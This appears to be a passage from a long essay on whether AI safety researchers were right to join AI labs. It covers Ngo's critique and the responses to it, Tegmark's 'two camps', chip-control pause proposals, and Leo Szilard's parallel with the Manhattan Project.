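Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than people expected, but thought this was mostly luck. He declined to weigh the benefits against the harms, because the result depends on counterfactuals that he thinks nobody can judge. One critic objected that he has to weigh them, because most of the people he accuses never denied that shortening timelines is bad, other things being equal. They thought the good they did would outweigh the harm, so the critic argued that Ngo can't show they reasoned badly without showing that it didn't.

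Ngo replied that some arguments are so one-sided that they look like excuses, regardless of the total. His example was Christiano's 2023 defence of RLHF, whose original version did not mention ChatGPT. That omission was odd two months after the launch and counts against the essay, but it is weaker evidence about why Christiano took up the work in 2017.

Other evidence about motives is mixed. A commenter pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton both left OpenAI for a small organisation that does alignment theory, which people chasing prestige would be unlikely to do. Ngo answered that people gain most of the prestige of a famous lab within a few years, so leaving is "not very inconsistent" with his account. He may be right, but if his account fits both joining a lab and leaving it, careers like these can't do much to confirm it.

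Somebody else recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised an early OpenAI paper that used human feedback to train models to summarise text. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had realised the method would break down if they pushed it too far, and had measured how far they could push it. Ngo found this surprising and said it might move him a little from thinking the work went wrong predictably towards thinking it was "a reasonable bet at the time".

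Several readers offered explanations that rely less on self-deception. One thought people simply disagree about whether AI will do most of the work of aligning its successors, and about whether to care more about survival or about how good the future will be if people survive. Another blamed enthusiasm. LessWrong grew out of a movement that hoped superintelligence would cure death, and its members still get excited about each new model. Researchers in AI ethics mostly dislike the technology, so they don't accidentally advance it. A third suggested that people who seek power rise in competitive fields, so a movement's leaders can be self-serving while most of its members are sincere.

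The researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team did not recognise their own thinking in the essay at all, and remembered telling colleagues at the time that the honesty argument was obviously a bad reason to build WebGPT. So there was some dissent inside the lab, but it stayed there, as one would expect from Ngo's account of the group.

### Ngo's norms, and what they cost

Ngo compares many arguments for speeding up AI safely to a fund manager's promise to ride a bubble and sell before it bursts. The plan might work for one person, but others are making the same calculation, and each of them makes the bubble bigger. He therefore proposes in *What just happened?* that people act as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves. They should state publicly which beliefs a big decision depends on, and say so when those beliefs change or turn out to be wrong. They should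 also sometimes give up money, prestige or power, as MIRI did when it kept its research private by default.

In the comments, Ngo went further and suggested treating any appeal to a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate as a rationalisation, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. One critic objected that such a strict norm would demand conformity and rule out good plans along with bad ones. The critic preferred that people earnestly do their best with such questions, even though some will fool themselves. Ngo replied that anyone without an alternative should "sit on a beach somewhere" instead of contributing to an unhealthy system.

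The rule about choosing for many people can also support either side. The commenter who defended the labs in effect applied it by asking what would happen if everyone worried about extinction stayed away from AI, and concluded that only the unworried would build it. Ngo would have them all stay away from unethical organisations. The rule can't settle which of them is right, because that depends on how much good worried people do inside a lab.

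Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies how multiple AI systems behave together, says the group got "zero credit" for holding back ideas that it thought would advance capabilities. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed letting language models work things out in writing, and building software around them so that they could carry out longer tasks. It published nothing and went back to theory. Both ideas later became important. Until 2025, the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit thinks it would have become larger and more famous if it had pursued the ideas.

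He applied the same point to Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo holds up as a model of integrity for his conduct at OpenAI. People listened to Kokotajlo's warnings because he had worked there. If he had been more foresighted, he would have refused the job, and nobody would now cite him as an example. Ngo conceded that the point applies to him too, since his time at OpenAI gave him money and an audience. He also conceded that Ben Hoffman, who criticised the lab early and from outside, never got much attention. He hopes that smaller communities will learn to honour people for what they decline to do. Some may have started to, as Oliver Habryka says that in his circle, working for a lab now badly damages a person's reputation.

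Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, thinks speeding up one's favourite lab is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. He called the idea of joining a lab to gain political leverage over it "currently weak", partly because employees will matter less as AI does more of the research. He still recommends the labs' safety teams, along with independent testers and government institutes. His position gives up much of what Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2017.

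### Two camps and several remedies

Max Tegmark's two camps also differ over remedies. Camp A wants to race "safely". It holds that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, and that its own company or country should therefore build it first. According to Tegmark, this camp tends to support voluntary commitments by companies. Camp B rejects the race and wants binding standards like those for medicines, which a company may not sell until it has shown that they are safe.

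He thinks two public statements show the difference. In 2023 people from both camps, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that AI might cause extinction. In 2025 Tegmark invited the heads of the leading American labs to sign a statement against building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and none did. An employee of one top company told him that he would have signed if he had not feared for his career, the sort of fear Ngo describes.

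A small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum casts doubt on the claim that most of the movement belongs to Camp A. Of the 39 voters, 13 per cent never wanted AGI, 26 per cent wanted some kind of pause now, and 21 per cent wanted one if AI reached a particular threshold. In total, 60 per cent favoured stopping in some form, while 5 per cent favoured speeding up in a safe American lab. The effective altruist who had made the claim replied that the voters didn't control the movement's money, and that the people who did had too much invested in Anthropic.

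The two camps were probably easier to tell apart in 2025 than they are now. Amodei has since called for binding rules, which is Camp B's policy, while running a company that follows Camp A's strategy. Ngo doesn't fully fit either camp. He admires pause campaigners' courage but fears that politicians would enact a "pause" that let one party, or the president's favourite company, carry on. A volunteer for one of the campaigns replied that the group has always asked for an international agreement on computing power, enforced through the chip supply.

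*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Alexander's blog, describes a detailed proposal of this kind from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all the existing ones. They would then put the chips in data centres that both countries can audit, so neither would have to trust the other. China might agree because it is currently behind, and an enforced tie would be better for it than losing.

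Every lab's founders have argued that they should build AI because someone else would anyway. If Altman was right in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, building it himself made some sense. An agreement that both sides can check would remove that premise, instead of asking one company to ignore it. Getting two governments to want such an agreement is hard, and insiders have not helped by saying for a decade that the race was unstoppable.

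### Leo Szilard's precedent

Other scientists have feared a technology and then helped to create it. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish results that might lead to a bomb, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. That summer, afraid that Germany would build a bomb first, Szilard helped to write the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. He then worked on the Manhattan Project. In July 1945 he organised a petition, which President Truman probably never saw, asking him not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on published terms.

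Szilard's case closely resembles that of OpenAI's founders, and Altman himself proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Like them, Szilard believed that somebody worse would succeed if he held back, and he lost control of the result. Historians have the same trouble measuring his influence. The letter at first produced only $6,000 for research, and a British report in 1941 did much more to persuade the American government that a bomb was feasible.

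Szilard's rival turned out to be much weaker than he feared. By 1942 the German army had given up hope of building a bomb in time to affect the war. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to beat, he left the Manhattan Project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. A sincere fear of a competitor can be mistaken, and a project that began because of a rival may continue after the rival drops out. The AI labs can at least see their competitors' products, but not the work they haven't released.

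The story also gives some support to people who think withholding research is worthwhile. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists, misled by impure samples, concluded that graphite wouldn't work and turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them, but keeping that one result secret may have mattered, even though Joliot-Curie had already published others.

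Szilard feared a government at war, while Altman and Musk feared a company whose AI lab's founders shared many of their worries. A single government paid for the Manhattan Project and could have cancelled it, but the AI labs compete for customers and investors. The most important difference is that physicists understood what a bomb would do and expected it to go off only when somebody chose to use it, whereas the AI safety community's main fear is that no one, including the people who built it, will be able to control a superintelligence.

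Making a bomb also takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which countries can produce only in large plants that inspectors can find. Similarly, only a few companies can make advanced chips, so plans to limit AI usually begin with them. But a country that steals the design of a bomb still has to build one, while anyone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough computers to run it.
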